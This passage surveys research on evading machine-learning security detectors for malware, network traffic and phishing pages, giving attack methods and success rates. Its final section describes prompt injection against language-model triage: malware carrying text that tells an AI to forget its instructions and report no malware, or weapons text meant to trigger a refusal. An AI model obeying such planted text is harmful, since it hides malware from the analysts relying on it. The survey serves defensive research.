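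The 500 files came from a collection of 10,980. Most of the others were excluded because they showed no network activity in the team's sandbox, and the 500 all exploited one of two old flaws in Adobe Reader. Xu and colleagues argue that this wouldn't hinder a real attacker, who knows what the malware should do and can build a suitable test for it. That seems right, but it doesn't show that every kind of PDF malware is equally easy to disguise. The selection also showed that Hidost missed 882 of the 1,384 working files before anyone tried to evade it.

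A real attacker might find the search harder, because it needs precise scores for thousands of versions from a detector that doesn't change in the meantime. An attacker with a private copy of the detector can get those scores, but one who sees only whether a mail server delivers or blocks a message learns much less.

### 170,000 Android apps

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their account on Drebin, using 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018. They also attacked Sec-SVM, a hardened version of Drebin that limits the weight of any single feature. For example, if no weight can exceed 0.25 in magnitude, an attacker must add at least ten features to lower an app's score from 2.5 to 0, whereas three or four might be enough without the limit.

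Their method copies pieces of working code from benign apps, along with their dependencies, into a malicious app. The copied code sits behind a condition that is never true, so it never runs and can't interfere with the malware. Drebin correctly detects that the code is in the file. To keep a cleaning step from detecting and deleting the dead code, the team based the conditions on 3SAT, the logic problem that Moser and colleagues had used to obstruct static analysis.

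They handled side effects much as the app's author in the example would. They put each piece of code into a nearly empty app, recorded all the features that came with it, and discarded the piece if those features together made the app look more malicious. Early trials added too many permissions, so they also rejected any piece that needed more than one new permission or any permission that Android classes as dangerous.

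Before the attack, Drebin caught 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, and Sec-SVM, the hardened detector, caught 4,108. The team then altered the apps that each detector had caught, using full knowledge of how that detector worked. Every altered app that their software managed to build got past the detector that had caught the original.

The software failed with errors on 10.5% of apps in the easiest setting and 26.7% in the hardest, and the 100% success rate leaves those apps out. An attacker using the same tool would therefore have succeeded with between 73.3% and 89.5% of the apps. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to bugs in a research tool, which better programming could presumably fix. Their test of whether the apps still worked was also fairly light, as they only installed and started each one on an emulator. They relied mainly on the argument that code which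 never runs can't change what an app does.

Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, but this was not much of an obstacle because one piece of copied code can bring many features with it. Apps altered to evade Sec-SVM differed only slightly in size and other general statistics from those altered to evade Drebin, and inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app. Sec-SVM's designers had measured its strength by the number of features an attacker must change, which overstated the protection. PDFRate's designers had instead underestimated its protection, since their attack on vectors was far more damaging than the same attack on files.

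Since the copied code never runs, it would make no difference to a detector that records behaviour.

### Windows programs in 2026

*PhantomCall* (2026) describes an attack on detectors that represent a Windows program as a graph of which functions call which others. The attack adds functions that do run but have no effect on the rest of the program, and makes existing parts of the program call them. Like the search of Xu and colleagues, it needs only the detector's score.

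The researchers tested it on malware collected in 2025, against three detectors. MalConv reads a program's raw bytes, MalGraph combines the call graph with the structure inside each function, and SAFE+GNN uses only the call graph and a numerical summary of each function. They compared it with MalGuise, an earlier attack that alters real programs without adding functions, and SRL, a feature-space attack. The table gives the share of detected malware that got past each detector at a false-positive rate of 1%, using the best version of PhantomCall:

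| Detector | SRL (vectors only) | MalGuise | PhantomCall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | – | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| MalGraph | 30.1% | 82.2% | 96.9% |
| SAFE+GNN | 0.0% | 0.9% | 85.0% |

SRL produces no working programs, so even its 30.1% represents no malware that anyone could use. (The PhantomCall team had to write its own version of SRL after getting no reply from its author, and the original might have done better.)

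The last row shows how much an attack's success can depend on whether it changes the features that a detector uses. MalGuise changes the structure inside functions, which has little effect on SAFE+GNN. PhantomCall reports that removing only the added functions from its attack cut its success against SAFE+GNN from 85.0% to 0.1%.

SAFE+GNN is vulnerable because it averages over all the functions in a program. Suppose a program has 500 functions whose average representation is m, and an attacker adds 3,000 whose average is a. The new average is

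(500m + 3,000a) / 3,500 ≈ 0.14m + 0.86a

so the original functions now contribute only about a seventh of what the classifier receives. The attack did need additions on this scale, with 2,500 to 3,500 functions at each place it altered. The median program grew by 16.5%. Against MalConv and MalGraph, one to three functions at each place were enough, and the median program grew by less than half a percent.

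To test whether the malware still worked, the team compared the sequence of requests each altered program made to Windows with the sequence from the original. They ran the original twice to measure how much its behaviour varied between runs. Between 86% and 97% of the altered programs passed, depending on the detector and threshold. Many of the programs that failed in the attacks on MalConv and MalGraph read data from a fixed position near the end of their own file, and the added code had moved that data. Counting the failures, the attack on MalConv produced working, undetected malware in roughly 87% of cases rather than 99.5%.

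The team also left out packed programs, so the results don't directly apply to much of the malware in circulation.

A defender who knew about the attack could look for traces of it. One rule, which looked for code in unusual parts of the file, caught every altered program but also flagged 9.5% of benign ones. A narrower rule, which also required that none of the functions there called any others, caught 99.9% of altered programs and flagged only 0.1% of benign ones. The attacker could reduce the narrower rule's detection rate to 10.5% by making the added functions call each other, but this also lowered the attack's success rate against SAFE+GNN from 85.0% to 50.7%. The rule would therefore have some value even against an attacker who knew about it. After the detectors were retrained on altered programs, the attack's success rates were between 26% and 83%.

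*Learning to Look Benign* (Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler set of features, the Windows functions that a program imports. Its dataset recorded which of 2,713 imports each of 3,799 programs had. The benign programs fell into five categories, such as office tools and security tools. The attack tried to make malware resemble a chosen category, and it could add imports but not remove them.

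Their detector recognised 87.5% of the malware before the attack and 30% after 20 imports were added to each sample. It put 99% of the samples it missed in the category the attacker intended. Adding popular or random imports instead worked less well at every number the team tried, from 5 to 50.

The main results come from altering feature vectors rather than files, but the difference should matter less than usual here, because someone can add an entry to a program's import list without touching the existing code, and each entry changes one feature. For additions, this is close to the condition in the second theorem. The team also altered some real programs and submitted them to VirusTotal, where the number of engines flagging them fell by 54.5% on average. The attack therefore had some effect on detectors other than the one it was designed for, even though they may use many features besides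 imports. It might fail, however, if a defender's preprocessing ignored imports that the program's code never uses.

### When does no evasive version exist?

The high success rates in these studies might suggest that an attacker can always find a way through. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, argues that nobody can guarantee this. Let V(z) be the set of all versions of a malicious file z that keep its function, and let D(z′) be 1 if the detector flags version z′ and 0 if it doesn't. The versions that evade the detector form the set

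E(z, D) = {z′ in V(z) such that D(z′) = 0}

If the detector flags every version in V(z), this set is empty and no attack can succeed, however clever the search.

Rullo adds that even when evasive versions exist, no fixed number of attempts is enough to find one for every file, detector and method of attack. This is true of the search methods people use in practice, which may get stuck or run out of time. But if the attacker accepts a limit on file size and a fixed set of tests of whether the file still works, the number of files to try is finite. An exhaustive search would then eventually find any that pass the tests and evade the detector, though there are far too many files for this to matter in practice.

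Rullo also ran 11 existing attacks against MalConv, using five malicious programs from each of 57 families. The most successful attack found evasive versions of 96.5% of the programs, and the least successful found them for 1%. When he combined all 11, he found evasive versions of all but 1.7% of the programs, or about five of the 285.

We can't infer from that 1.7% how often E is empty. Rullo limited each attack to 15 or 80 rounds, depending on its type, so a longer search might have found versions for the remaining five programs. He wanted the altered programs only as training data, so he didn't check whether they still worked, and some of the apparent successes may have been broken files.

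The formal argument shows that a detector could leave the attacker with no options, but not whether such a detector would be useful. A detector that flags every file makes E empty for all malware, but it also blocks every benign document. Making E empty at an acceptable false-positive rate is difficult. Two approaches are to rely on conserved features, which an attacker can't change without losing the malicious function, and to use a monotone classifier, whose score never falls when a feature value rises.

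## What can attackers shape in network traffic and web pages?

An attacker has less control over network traffic than over a file, because the computer at the other end and the network in between also shape the traffic. A malware author can choose every byte of a program, but someone scanning a company's network can't choose how the company's computers reply or how long the replies take. Web pages are more like files, since a phisher writes the whole page.

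### How traffic becomes numbers

Many machine-learning intrusion detectors work on summaries of packets. Software called a flow meter groups packets into flows. A flow is all the packets that travel between the same two addresses and ports, using the same protocol, within a limited time. For each flow, the software calculates figures such as the duration, number of packets and bytes in each direction, average packet size, gaps between packets, and counts of the flags that open and close a connection. It can do this without reading the packets' content, so the figures are available even when the traffic is encrypted.

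The time limits affect which patterns the features can capture. In *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection*, Nguyen-Huu, Phan and Nguyen-An (2026) ended a flow after 120 seconds of silence or 30 minutes of activity, so an infected computer that contacts its attacker every five minutes produces a series of short flows, none of which contains the five-minute interval. They therefore added nine features that summarise all the flows from the same computer to the same server and port.

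A sender controls some features much more than others:

| Feature | What determines it |
|---|---|
| Gaps between the sender's packets | The sender, plus delays in the network |
| Sizes of the sender's packets | The sender, who can add padding but must still send the content |
| Flags on the sender's packets | The sender, within the rules of the protocol |
| Sizes and timing of replies | The other computer, plus delays in the network |
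| Duration and total bytes | Both sides together |

An attacker who runs the server that an infected computer contacts controls both ends, and so can shape the replies too.

The features also have to agree with one another. In a flow of n packets,

duration = (n − 1) × average gap

so ten packets with an average gap of 2 seconds last 18 seconds. If the sender slows down to an average gap of 5 seconds, the duration becomes 45 seconds. A feature vector with an average gap of 5 seconds and a duration of 18 seconds describes traffic that can't exist. The researchers behind *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) measured how often their feature-space attacks broke such rules, and repeated the attacks with the rules enforced. This is a useful check, but a vector can pass it and still require replies that the other computer would never send.

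Even when an attacker can convert altered features back into packets, the conversion may undo the changes. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied an attack called PANDA, which represents 235 packets as an image and alters only the pixels that encode the gaps between them. Software can decode the image back into packets, so the attacker seems to avoid having to reverse the feature extractor. The altered images clearly shifted the detector's score while they were in memory. But when the researchers saved them as packet recordings and read the recordings back, the scores returned almost to their original malicious values. Much of the change was lost because a recording stores times in whole microseconds and its timestamps must move forward.

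Bunzel and Siwakoti also built two detectors for this kind of manipulation. The better one caught 99.7% of the altered samples, but they tested it on the images in memory, which overstate what an attacker could send. The other caught 98.6% of samples from saved recordings. They designed both around PANDA's timing changes and, in the tests, assumed the attacker didn't know about the detectors.

### Errors in the flow meter

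A flow meter can also produce wrong numbers when nobody is attacking it. CIC-IDS2017, one of the most widely used intrusion datasets, covers 40 hours of traffic over five days. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity extracted about 80 features from this traffic with its own tool, CICFlowMeter. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists problems that users later reported, including duplicated packets and features, wrongly constructed flows, inconsistent timestamps and wrong labels.

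*A Novel Approach to Network Traffic Analysis* (2025) describes faults in the tool itself, which miscalculated some features, misidentified protocols, and sometimes swapped the source and destination of a flow, attributing the attacker's packets to the victim. The tool also failed to treat a TCP reset, which ends a connection abruptly, as the end of a flow, so packets from two separate connections could end up in one flow with a duration that was wrong for both.

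Several teams repaired or rewrote the tool and extracted the features again from the original packets. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) used a different tool, HERA, and compared four classifiers on the old and new features. The classifiers already had accuracies above 99% with the old features. The new features substantially improved the true-positive rate of all four, although the overall improvement was not drastic. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* cites work by Lanvin and colleagues, who found that the errors substantially changed reported detection performance.

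The high original accuracy did not reveal the problem because, when one tool processes both the training and test data, a classifier can learn from the tool's errors as easily as from real differences in the traffic. Problems appear when a company runs the classifier with another flow meter. According to *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024), even the repaired CICFlowMeter lacks the standard limit on how long an active flow can last. A busy two-hour connection could then be one flow in the dataset but four flows in a company that uses a 30-minute limit. This breaks the assumption that the classifier is trained and used in the same environment, even without an attacker.

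Two tools can also disagree when neither is faulty. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues combined features from two tools, one that recorded which computer had opened a connection and another that recorded which computer had sent each message. The team linked only 52.8% of the flows when it matched the two sets of records directly, but linked all of them when it ignored the direction.

### Forging one view or two

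Those combined features were for detecting command-and-control traffic, in which an infected computer contacts an attacker's server for instructions. Most of this traffic now uses TLS, the encryption that also protects ordinary websites, so a detector can't read the content. It can still use flow features and the visible part of the TLS handshake, in which the two computers agree on how to encrypt the connection.

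Nguyen-Huu and colleagues tested whether a detector is harder to evade when it uses both the flow view and the handshake view. They took 17,577 flows from 62 recordings of infections involving Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack-simulation tool that criminals also use, and labelled 55.1% of the flows as command traffic. The flow view had 67 features and the handshake view had 16, and one feature appeared in both.

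They measured performance with the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where R is the true-positive rate and P is the share of alarms that are correct. A detector that flagged every flow would have R = 1 and P = 0.551, for an F1 score of 0.711, so this is the baseline to beat.

| Detector and test | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Flow view, no attack | 0.856 |
| Flow view, flow features forged | 0.077 |
| Both views, no attack | 0.859 |
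| Both views, both sets of features forged | about 0.07 |
| Flagging every flow | 0.711 |

When the attacker forged only one view, a detector that used both views still partly worked. Combining the views raised the number of features the attacker had to forge from 15 to 54. But when the attacker forged both views, every configuration's score fell to about 0.07.

Comparing the result with the 0.711 baseline makes the collapse look slightly worse than it is, because the baseline depends on how common command traffic is in the test. When the team counted each combination of computer, server and port once, only 4.2% were malicious. Flagging all of these combinations would give an F1 score of about 0.08.

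The forgery was also a feature-space attack. The team replaced the attacked features of each malicious flow with those of a random benign flow, which amounts to perfect imitation. A detector is unlikely to catch a malicious flow whose features are nearly all benign, so much of the collapse was predictable. The experiment shows that the unchanged features, including durations and flag counts, were not enough to prevent it. But keeping the original duration while replacing the gaps can produce the kind of impossible flow described above. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues call their result an upper bound on the attacker's power, and a real attacker might do considerably worse.

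As with Sec-SVM, the hardened Android detector, the number of changed features is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. Changing the handshake takes a few minutes of editing configuration files. Disguising the flow means sending messages less regularly, padding them or adding other traffic, which takes time and bandwidth and can make the connection less stable. The second view is therefore useful mainly because forging it makes the attacker's tools less effective.

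Even before any attack, the detectors were also weak at the false-positive rates an operator might accept. At a 1% false-positive rate, the classifier trained on both views detected only 13.2% of the command traffic. Averaging the scores of four classifiers gave the best F1 score, 0.878, but detected none of the command traffic at that rate.

A mistake in calculating features could have hidden these weaknesses. Some handshake features record how often a value occurs. When the team deliberately calculated these frequencies from the whole dataset instead of only the training data, the F1 score of the handshake view rose by 0.28, whereas the best real improvement from combining the views was 0.022.

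### Does hiding the features help?

*Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion* (North, Kaluskar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether defenders can make evasion harder by keeping the list of features secret. It studied port scans, in which an attacker sends probes to find out which services a computer offers. Three classifiers, each using 154 features, ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. They detected between 91.1% and 99.8% of ordinary scan traffic.

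The attacker was a program that learned by trial and error. For each probe it chose a delay, a set of flags and a payload size, and then received a reward if the detector classified the probe as normal. Each probe also changed running totals that the detector used for later probes, so the choices had side effects. The team let the program see none of the features, the 20 most important ones, or all 154. The table gives the average share of probes that escaped detection near the end of training:

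| Classifier | No features visible | 20 visible | All visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 92.9% | 61.9% | 76.9% |
| Convolutional neural network | 84.3% | 84.9% | 98.1% |
| Simpler neural network | 97.6% | 96.3% | 98.3% |

Hiding the features didn't reliably help, and against XGBoost the attacker did best without seeing any. An attacker who can see the features can ignore them, so the lower figures with visible features must come from how this program learned, not from any protection gained by revealing them. Its results against XGBoost with 20 visible features ranged from 37.8% to 84.2% across three runs. An even simpler learning method that never looked at the features reached 97.4% against XGBoost and more than 98% against the two neural networks, though the team ran it only once per classifier.

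In all of these tests, the attacker learned the detector's verdict on every probe. That feedback was evidently enough to find evasive probes, but an outsider scanning a company's network wouldn't normally have it. Withholding verdicts may therefore protect a detector more than hiding its features would, though the study didn't test this.

Some of the evasive probes were also useless. When the program could see features, it often attacked XGBoost with one type of probe. All 5,940 recorded probes of this type drew the same reply, whichever port they reached, so they did not show which ports were open. The program was rewarded for avoiding detection, whether or not its probes revealed anything about the target. In the terms used for altered files, these probes did not preserve the attack's function.

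The percentages are also per probe. At an evasion rate of 92.9%, a scan of 1,000 ports would still set off about 71 alarms. An operator who counted alarms by source address would probably notice the scan, but one who judged each probe separately would let most of it through.

### Four places to interfere with a phishing detector

Someone who can't produce the desired features from outside could try to change them inside the detector. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022), in *SpacePhish*, set out where this could happen in a detector of phishing websites. They distinguished four "spaces", each of which requires different access:

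| Space | Example of a change | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Shorten the page's address or add links | The phisher's own website |
| Preprocessing | Make the extractor record a 40-character address as having 20 characters | Ability to alter the extraction process |
| Model | Replace the finished features, perhaps giving the address a length of zero | Ability to alter data just before classification |
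| Output | Change the verdict | Ability to alter the result |

The detector may check the features for impossible values after preprocessing, so an attacker in the preprocessing space still has to keep them consistent, but an attacker who changes them after the check does not.

The assumption of an untouched pipeline holds only when attackers change nothing but the website. Apruzzese and colleagues defend earlier research on feature-space attacks by arguing that an attacker who can write to the feature vector doesn't need a real object that matches it. For example, malware on a user's computer might tamper with a phishing detector in the browser.

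The argument is sound, but it means the earlier experiments describe an attacker who has already broken into the detector. That attacker might find it easier to change the verdict or switch the detector off. Most phishers have no such access, and many are phishing to get the password they would need for it. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that attacks inside the detector take much more effort and are unlikely in ordinary phishing.

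### How much do cheap changes achieve?

Apruzzese and colleagues built 18 detectors by combining two datasets, three learning algorithms and three feature sets, drawn from the page's address, its HTML code, or both. They tested each detector against 12 attacks, which combined four levels of attacker access or knowledge with three choices of features to target. They didn't test changes to the output, since these don't involve the classifier. They repeated everything 50 times with different training data.

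In the easiest attacks, the phisher changed only the website, with a rough idea of which features detectors use but no access to the classifier's verdicts and no knowledge of how it worked. The paper's summary puts the resulting fall in detection at 3–10%, but some detectors did much worse. On a dataset called δPhish, the true-positive rate of logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, fell from 0.86 to 0.36. The rates for the other two algorithms fell from nearly 0.95 to about 0.8. In a few cases the changes made phishing pages easier to detect, because the phisher was guessing.

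On the other dataset, Zenodo, Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the attack did not affect one detector, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) that used both address and HTML features. The statistical test gave p = 0.22, meaning that if the attack had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 22% of the time.

*Multi-SpacePhish* (Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti, 2024), an extended version of the study, reports the full results, which make this conclusion look too generous. The random forest's average true-positive rate fell from 0.97 to 0.94, but it varied too much between repetitions for the test to confirm the change. When the attacker altered only the HTML, the average also fell to 0.94 but varied very little, so this small effect was probably real.

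The same results show how much access inside the detector can matter. These are the average true-positive rates on Zenodo for attacks aimed at both the address and the HTML:

| Attack | Random forest | Convolutional neural network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Website, rough knowledge of features | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Website, knowledge of how the extractor works | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Preprocessing | 0.21 | 0.99 |
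| Model | 0.03 | 0.15 |

More access usually helped the attacker, but the preprocessing attack that nearly defeated the random forest failed against the neural network. The attacker still didn't know how either classifier weighted its features.

The extended study also tested 24 other ways of changing a page's HTML, and some did far more damage. On δPhish, adding a large amount of hidden content reduced the random forest's true-positive rate from 0.945 to 0.037. For a version that used only HTML features, the rate fell from 0.947 to zero. A user would see no difference in the page, and the phisher could make the change easily, without access to the detector. The losses in the first study were therefore modest because of the particular changes it tested.

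These figures are for the most effective of the new changes, and a phisher who couldn't test a detector might not choose it. The effect also varied between detectors. In a public evasion competition, the hidden content lowered the average scores of two detectors from about 0.9 to 0.02 but slightly raised the scores of four others.

Yuan and colleagues also combined changes to the website with changes during preprocessing, and they highlight a case where the detection rate fell from 0.95 to zero. But that combination included the hidden content, which by itself had already reduced the same detector's rate to zero, so the result doesn't show that the preprocessing change contributed anything.

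### Detectors that look at the page

Hidden HTML shouldn't affect a detector that examines what the user sees. Reference-based detectors take a screenshot of a page, find the logo, and compare it with a list of known brands. If the page shows a bank's logo but its address doesn't belong to the bank, the detector reports phishing.

Roh, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reference-based Phishing Detectors*, tested the whole process in DynaPhish, a recent detector of this kind. It uses one neural network to find logos, buttons and forms, another to identify the brand, and a third to recognise pages that ask for a password. They attacked it in three ways:

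| Attack | Phishing pages tested | True-positive rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent the first network from finding any objects | 5,000 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Mislead the brand and password-page networks | 2,000 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Cover half of the logo | 1,963 | 0.79 | 0.48 |

The first two attacks used detailed knowledge of the targeted networks to calculate small changes to the pixels. The third attack covered half of the logo and didn't require such knowledge. It reduced the true-positive rate to 0.48 when it covered half the width, but only to 0.74 when it covered half the height.

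DynaPhish resizes screenshots before examining them, but this barely weakened the calculated changes, whereas saving packets spoiled PANDA's. The first attack reduced the true-positive rate to 0.02 when the changes were already the size the network used, and to 0.03 when the team converted them to the screenshot's original size.

In earlier tests, the detectors' designers had found almost no successful attacks. Their defence rounded values inside the networks, which made the gradient useless for calculating an attack. Roh and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the gradient as if the rounding weren't there. Their attacks on the three individual networks then succeeded 84–96% of the time.

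Slightly blurring the image was a more promising defence. It raised the share of altered logos that the detector recognised as phishing from 1.5% to 72.9%. However, the team had calculated the alterations without accounting for the blur, so an attacker who expected it might do better.

### Ignoring what the user can't see

A detector can also keep using the HTML but discard the parts that don't appear on the screen. *PhishLang* (Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) describes a browser extension that extracts headings, links, forms and other parts of a page that matter to the user, then classifies the result with a small language model. In tests with 15 kinds of HTML changes that preserve a page's appearance and function, the original version missed between 4% and 21% of the altered phishing pages, depending on the change.

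They then changed the parser to ignore hidden elements. For eight of the 15 attacks, this reduced the misses to zero. If T adds only hidden content to a page z and the parser removes all of it, then

φ(T(z)) = φ(z)

so the verdict stays the same. Checking whether links and forms led anywhere stopped two more attacks completely. For attacks that the parser couldn't fully undo, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh also retrained the classifier on altered pages. For example, misses caused by disguised scripts fell from 20.9% to 1.5%.

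The equation holds only if the parser identifies the same content as hidden that the browser actually hides. PhishLang's parser looks for explicit instructions to hide an element, but a page can hide content in other ways, and a script can change what is visible after the page loads. Saha Roy and Nilizadeh considered making the parser ignore scripts that disable buttons, but this could remove too much, because legitimate forms often disable the "Submit" button until the user has filled in every field. They retrained the classifier instead, which reduced misses under that attack from 17.2% to 1.1%.

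## Do raw-byte and language-model detectors avoid the problem?

Some detectors learn directly from a program's bytes, so nobody has to write a parser or decide in advance which features matter. This removes some failures, such as losing part of a file when the parser crashes. But the detector still has to turn a file of any length into a fixed number of values before scoring it. That conversion is a feature extractor φ, even though training sets most of its details.

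### How MalConv reads a program

Several of the attacks above targeted MalConv, a raw-byte network. The original version reads the first 2 MB of a Windows program, and a widely used later version reads the first 1 MB. *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2021) describes how the network scores a file. It cuts off anything beyond the size limit and pads shorter files with a special symbol. A learned table, called an embedding, then replaces each byte with eight numbers, so that bytes with similar roles get similar numbers. Next, 128 learned filters process the file in windows of 500 bytes. The network keeps only each filter's highest value across the whole file, and its final layers turn these 128 values into a score.

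An attacker can exploit several of these steps. The smaller version of MalConv gives two files the same score if their first 1 MB is the same, whatever comes later. *Malware Makeover* (Lucas, Sharif and colleagues, 2021) left large programs out of its tests because an attack could otherwise succeed just by moving malicious code past the detector's input limit. Gmail's file-type model ignores far more of a file than MalConv does.

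Keeping only the highest values creates another weakness. If filter j gives window w the value aⱼ(w), the network keeps

hⱼ = max over all windows w of aⱼ(w)

Suppose the highest value in a malicious program is 0.7, and an attacker appends data that scores 0.9. Then hⱼ becomes 0.9, and the 0.7 never reaches the final layers. If those layers treat a high hⱼ as a sign of benign software, the program looks less suspicious. The network doesn't record where the 0.9 came from, so data that never runs can count as much as working code.

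MalConv and Windows can also differ in which bytes they use. Windows programs still begin with a header for DOS, an older operating system. Modern Windows uses only two of the header's fields, but MalConv reads all of it. The assumption that a detector reads a file the same way the operating system does can therefore fail even when the detector has no parser.

### Added bytes and rewritten code

From 2018 onwards, researchers attacked raw-byte networks by adding bytes to the end of a program, filling unused gaps inside it, or changing the DOS header. Demetrio and colleagues compared these methods on 104 malicious programs, using full access to each network and a threshold that gave a 0.1% false-positive rate. MalConv still detected 38% of the programs after the attack appended bytes, 23% after it changed 58 header bytes, and 7% after it enlarged the header. (The network had detected 92% of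 the malware in a standard test set, but those were different files, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the attacks.)

Appending bytes did little against another network that read only the first 100 KB, because in longer programs the added bytes fell past that limit. Such a limit also lets an attacker hide code beyond it.

The team also tested the altered programs on a conventional classifier with 2,381 hand-designed features, which still detected 94–99% of them. The changes had not been calculated to fool that classifier, and a different attack, which added content from benign programs, did work against it. Still, the raw-byte networks were more sensitive to small byte changes than the conventional classifier was.

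A defender can often remove added bytes before classification. Lucas and colleagues found that one appending attack succeeded 98–100% of the time when it could enlarge programs by 5%, but that overwriting with zeros the parts of the file that contain no instructions was a fairly easy defence. They therefore rewrote the working code, replacing instructions with equivalent ones or moving them elsewhere. Random changes got at most four of 100 programs past each of three networks. When the team used the network's gradient to choose the changes, and again allowed 5% growth, it found versions of every program that evaded all three networks, except for one program against one network. It tried each program ten times and counted a success if any attempt worked.

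Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, found much less evasion with the older methods. The study attacked 1,000 malicious files that its own copy of MalConv had detected:

| Change | Files that evaded detection |
|---|---|
| Append 1–100 KB of random bytes | 0% |
| Append bytes from benign programs | 0–1% |
| Apply a known change to the DOS header | 0.1% |
| Append 1 KB calculated with full access to the network | 2.6% |
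| Append 10 KB calculated with full access to the network | 16.8% |

The two copies of MalConv had the same basic design but different training data, and they relied on different parts of a file. Demetrio and colleagues concluded that theirs relied heavily on the header. In Canale's copy, the DOS header accounted for 0.8% of the influence on the score and the body of the file for 86%, which explains why the header attack failed. An attack that works on one copy of MalConv may therefore fail on another.

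That doesn't mean Canale's copy is robust. The calculated padding took only 20 steps, whereas Lucas and colleagues allowed up to 200, and Canale didn't test rewritten code. The last two rows of the table also show that bytes with no function could still change the verdict.

### Learning the compiler instead of the malware

Canale's copy of MalConv also failed even without an attacker. The study used 184,103 Windows programs, and MalConv caught 99.92% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. But a classifier that only counted how often each byte value occurred gave a random malicious file a higher score than a random benign one 99% of the time. Such a simple method shouldn't work so well unless the malicious and benign collections differ in some obvious way.

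One difference was the toolchain (the compiler and related software that turn source code into a program). Canale had excluded from the training data 3,634 benign programs built with Microsoft's compiler. MalConv gave 18% of them a suspicion score above 0.999. To flag no more than 1% of these programs, an operator would have to set the threshold so high that MalConv caught no malware. At a threshold of 0.5, MalConv would send 29.9% of them to a sandbox for further checks, compared with 0.09% of benign programs from familiar toolchains.

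A related network that reads whole files of up to 64 MB would have sent 31%, so truncation wasn't the cause. A classifier using hand-designed features did much better and still caught 99.2% of the malware when the benign programs came from the unfamiliar toolchain.

Hand-designed features failed on macOS, however. In Canale's collection, 65% of the malware from the training period contained versions for two kinds of processor in one file, and none of the benign programs did. During validation, a classifier that used only header features ranked malicious files above benign ones 99.9% of the time. In the newest two weeks of data, only 17% of the malware had this format, and the classifier ranked files correctly just 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. A classifier that used byte counts still did so 97.8% of the time. On Linux, 61% of benign programs but only 0.85% of malware used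 a format that can load at any memory address, so a classifier could learn a similar shortcut there.

None of these formats makes a program malicious. Malware authors might change format for ordinary technical reasons, without knowing that a detector relied on the old one.

### Writing network traffic as text

Language models read text, so other software has to convert network traffic before they can process it. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026) compared RoBERTa, a small language model, with XGBoost, a decision-tree method. Both received the same 29 measurements of each network flow. For RoBERTa, software wrote each measurement as a name and a value, and a tokeniser then split this text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. RoBERTa therefore depended on the flow meter as much as XGBoost did, and also on these two conversions.

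Atif and Ali tested the models on data from two networks, UNSW and CIC. The table gives their F1 scores:

| Test | XGBoost | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Train and test on UNSW | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| Train on UNSW, test on CIC | 0.812 | 0.658 |
| Train on CIC, test on UNSW | 0.073 | 0.060 |
| UNSW attacks moved 20% towards benign traffic | 0.619 | 0.968 |
| UNSW attacks moved 50% towards benign traffic | 0.772 | 0.945 |

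In the second row, both models caught 87% of the attacks, but RoBERTa wrongly flagged 78% of benign flows, compared with 27% for XGBoost. Both false-positive rates are too high for practical use. RoBERTa did better than XGBoost only in the last two rows, where its false-positive rate stayed at 0.8%, so it wasn't catching attacks by flagging everything.

Those two rows come from a feature-space attack. Atif and Ali moved each malicious flow's features x towards the average benign flow μ:

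x′ = (1 − ε)x + εμ

with ε set to 0.2 and 0.5. They ruled out negative values and fractions of a packet, and left features such as the protocol unchanged. But they didn't build any traffic to match, so the results may not carry over to real attacks.

The attack was also quite crude. It moved every flow towards the same point and used no information about either model. XGBoost did better at 50% than at 20%. An attacker who studied RoBERTa might find changes that worked much better. Atif and Ali trained RoBERTa only once for each condition, so the result is limited evidence that language models are generally harder to evade.

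### When the evidence contains instructions

Security teams also use larger language models for triage, which means deciding which files or alerts a human analyst should examine. The operator's instructions I and the material from the object reach the model M as one piece of text:

verdict = M(I + φ(z))

where + means joining the texts. The attacker may have written part of φ(z), such as a file name, a command or a comment in a program. An ordinary classifier can only treat these words as features. A language model can also follow them as instructions, because nothing in the joined text reliably separates the operator's words from the attacker's. Planting instructions in this way is called prompt injection.

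Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early example in malware, a program called Skynet that someone uploaded to VirusTotal in June 2025. The program contained text instructing an AI system to forget its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point tested it on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued their analysis instead of following the text. The program looked unfinished and may have been an experiment, but it also checked for sandboxes in several ways, so its author was planning for more than one kind of analysis.

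Some malware from 2026 is meant to stop the analysis rather than dictate its result. *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (Ferreira, 2026) describes text about weapons meant to make a model refuse to continue before it reaches the malicious code. ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes a code comment that uses the same idea and has no effect when the program runs. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Russian hackers had put the comment in a malicious script. Public reports don't identify any model or security product that the comment defeated, according to BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026).

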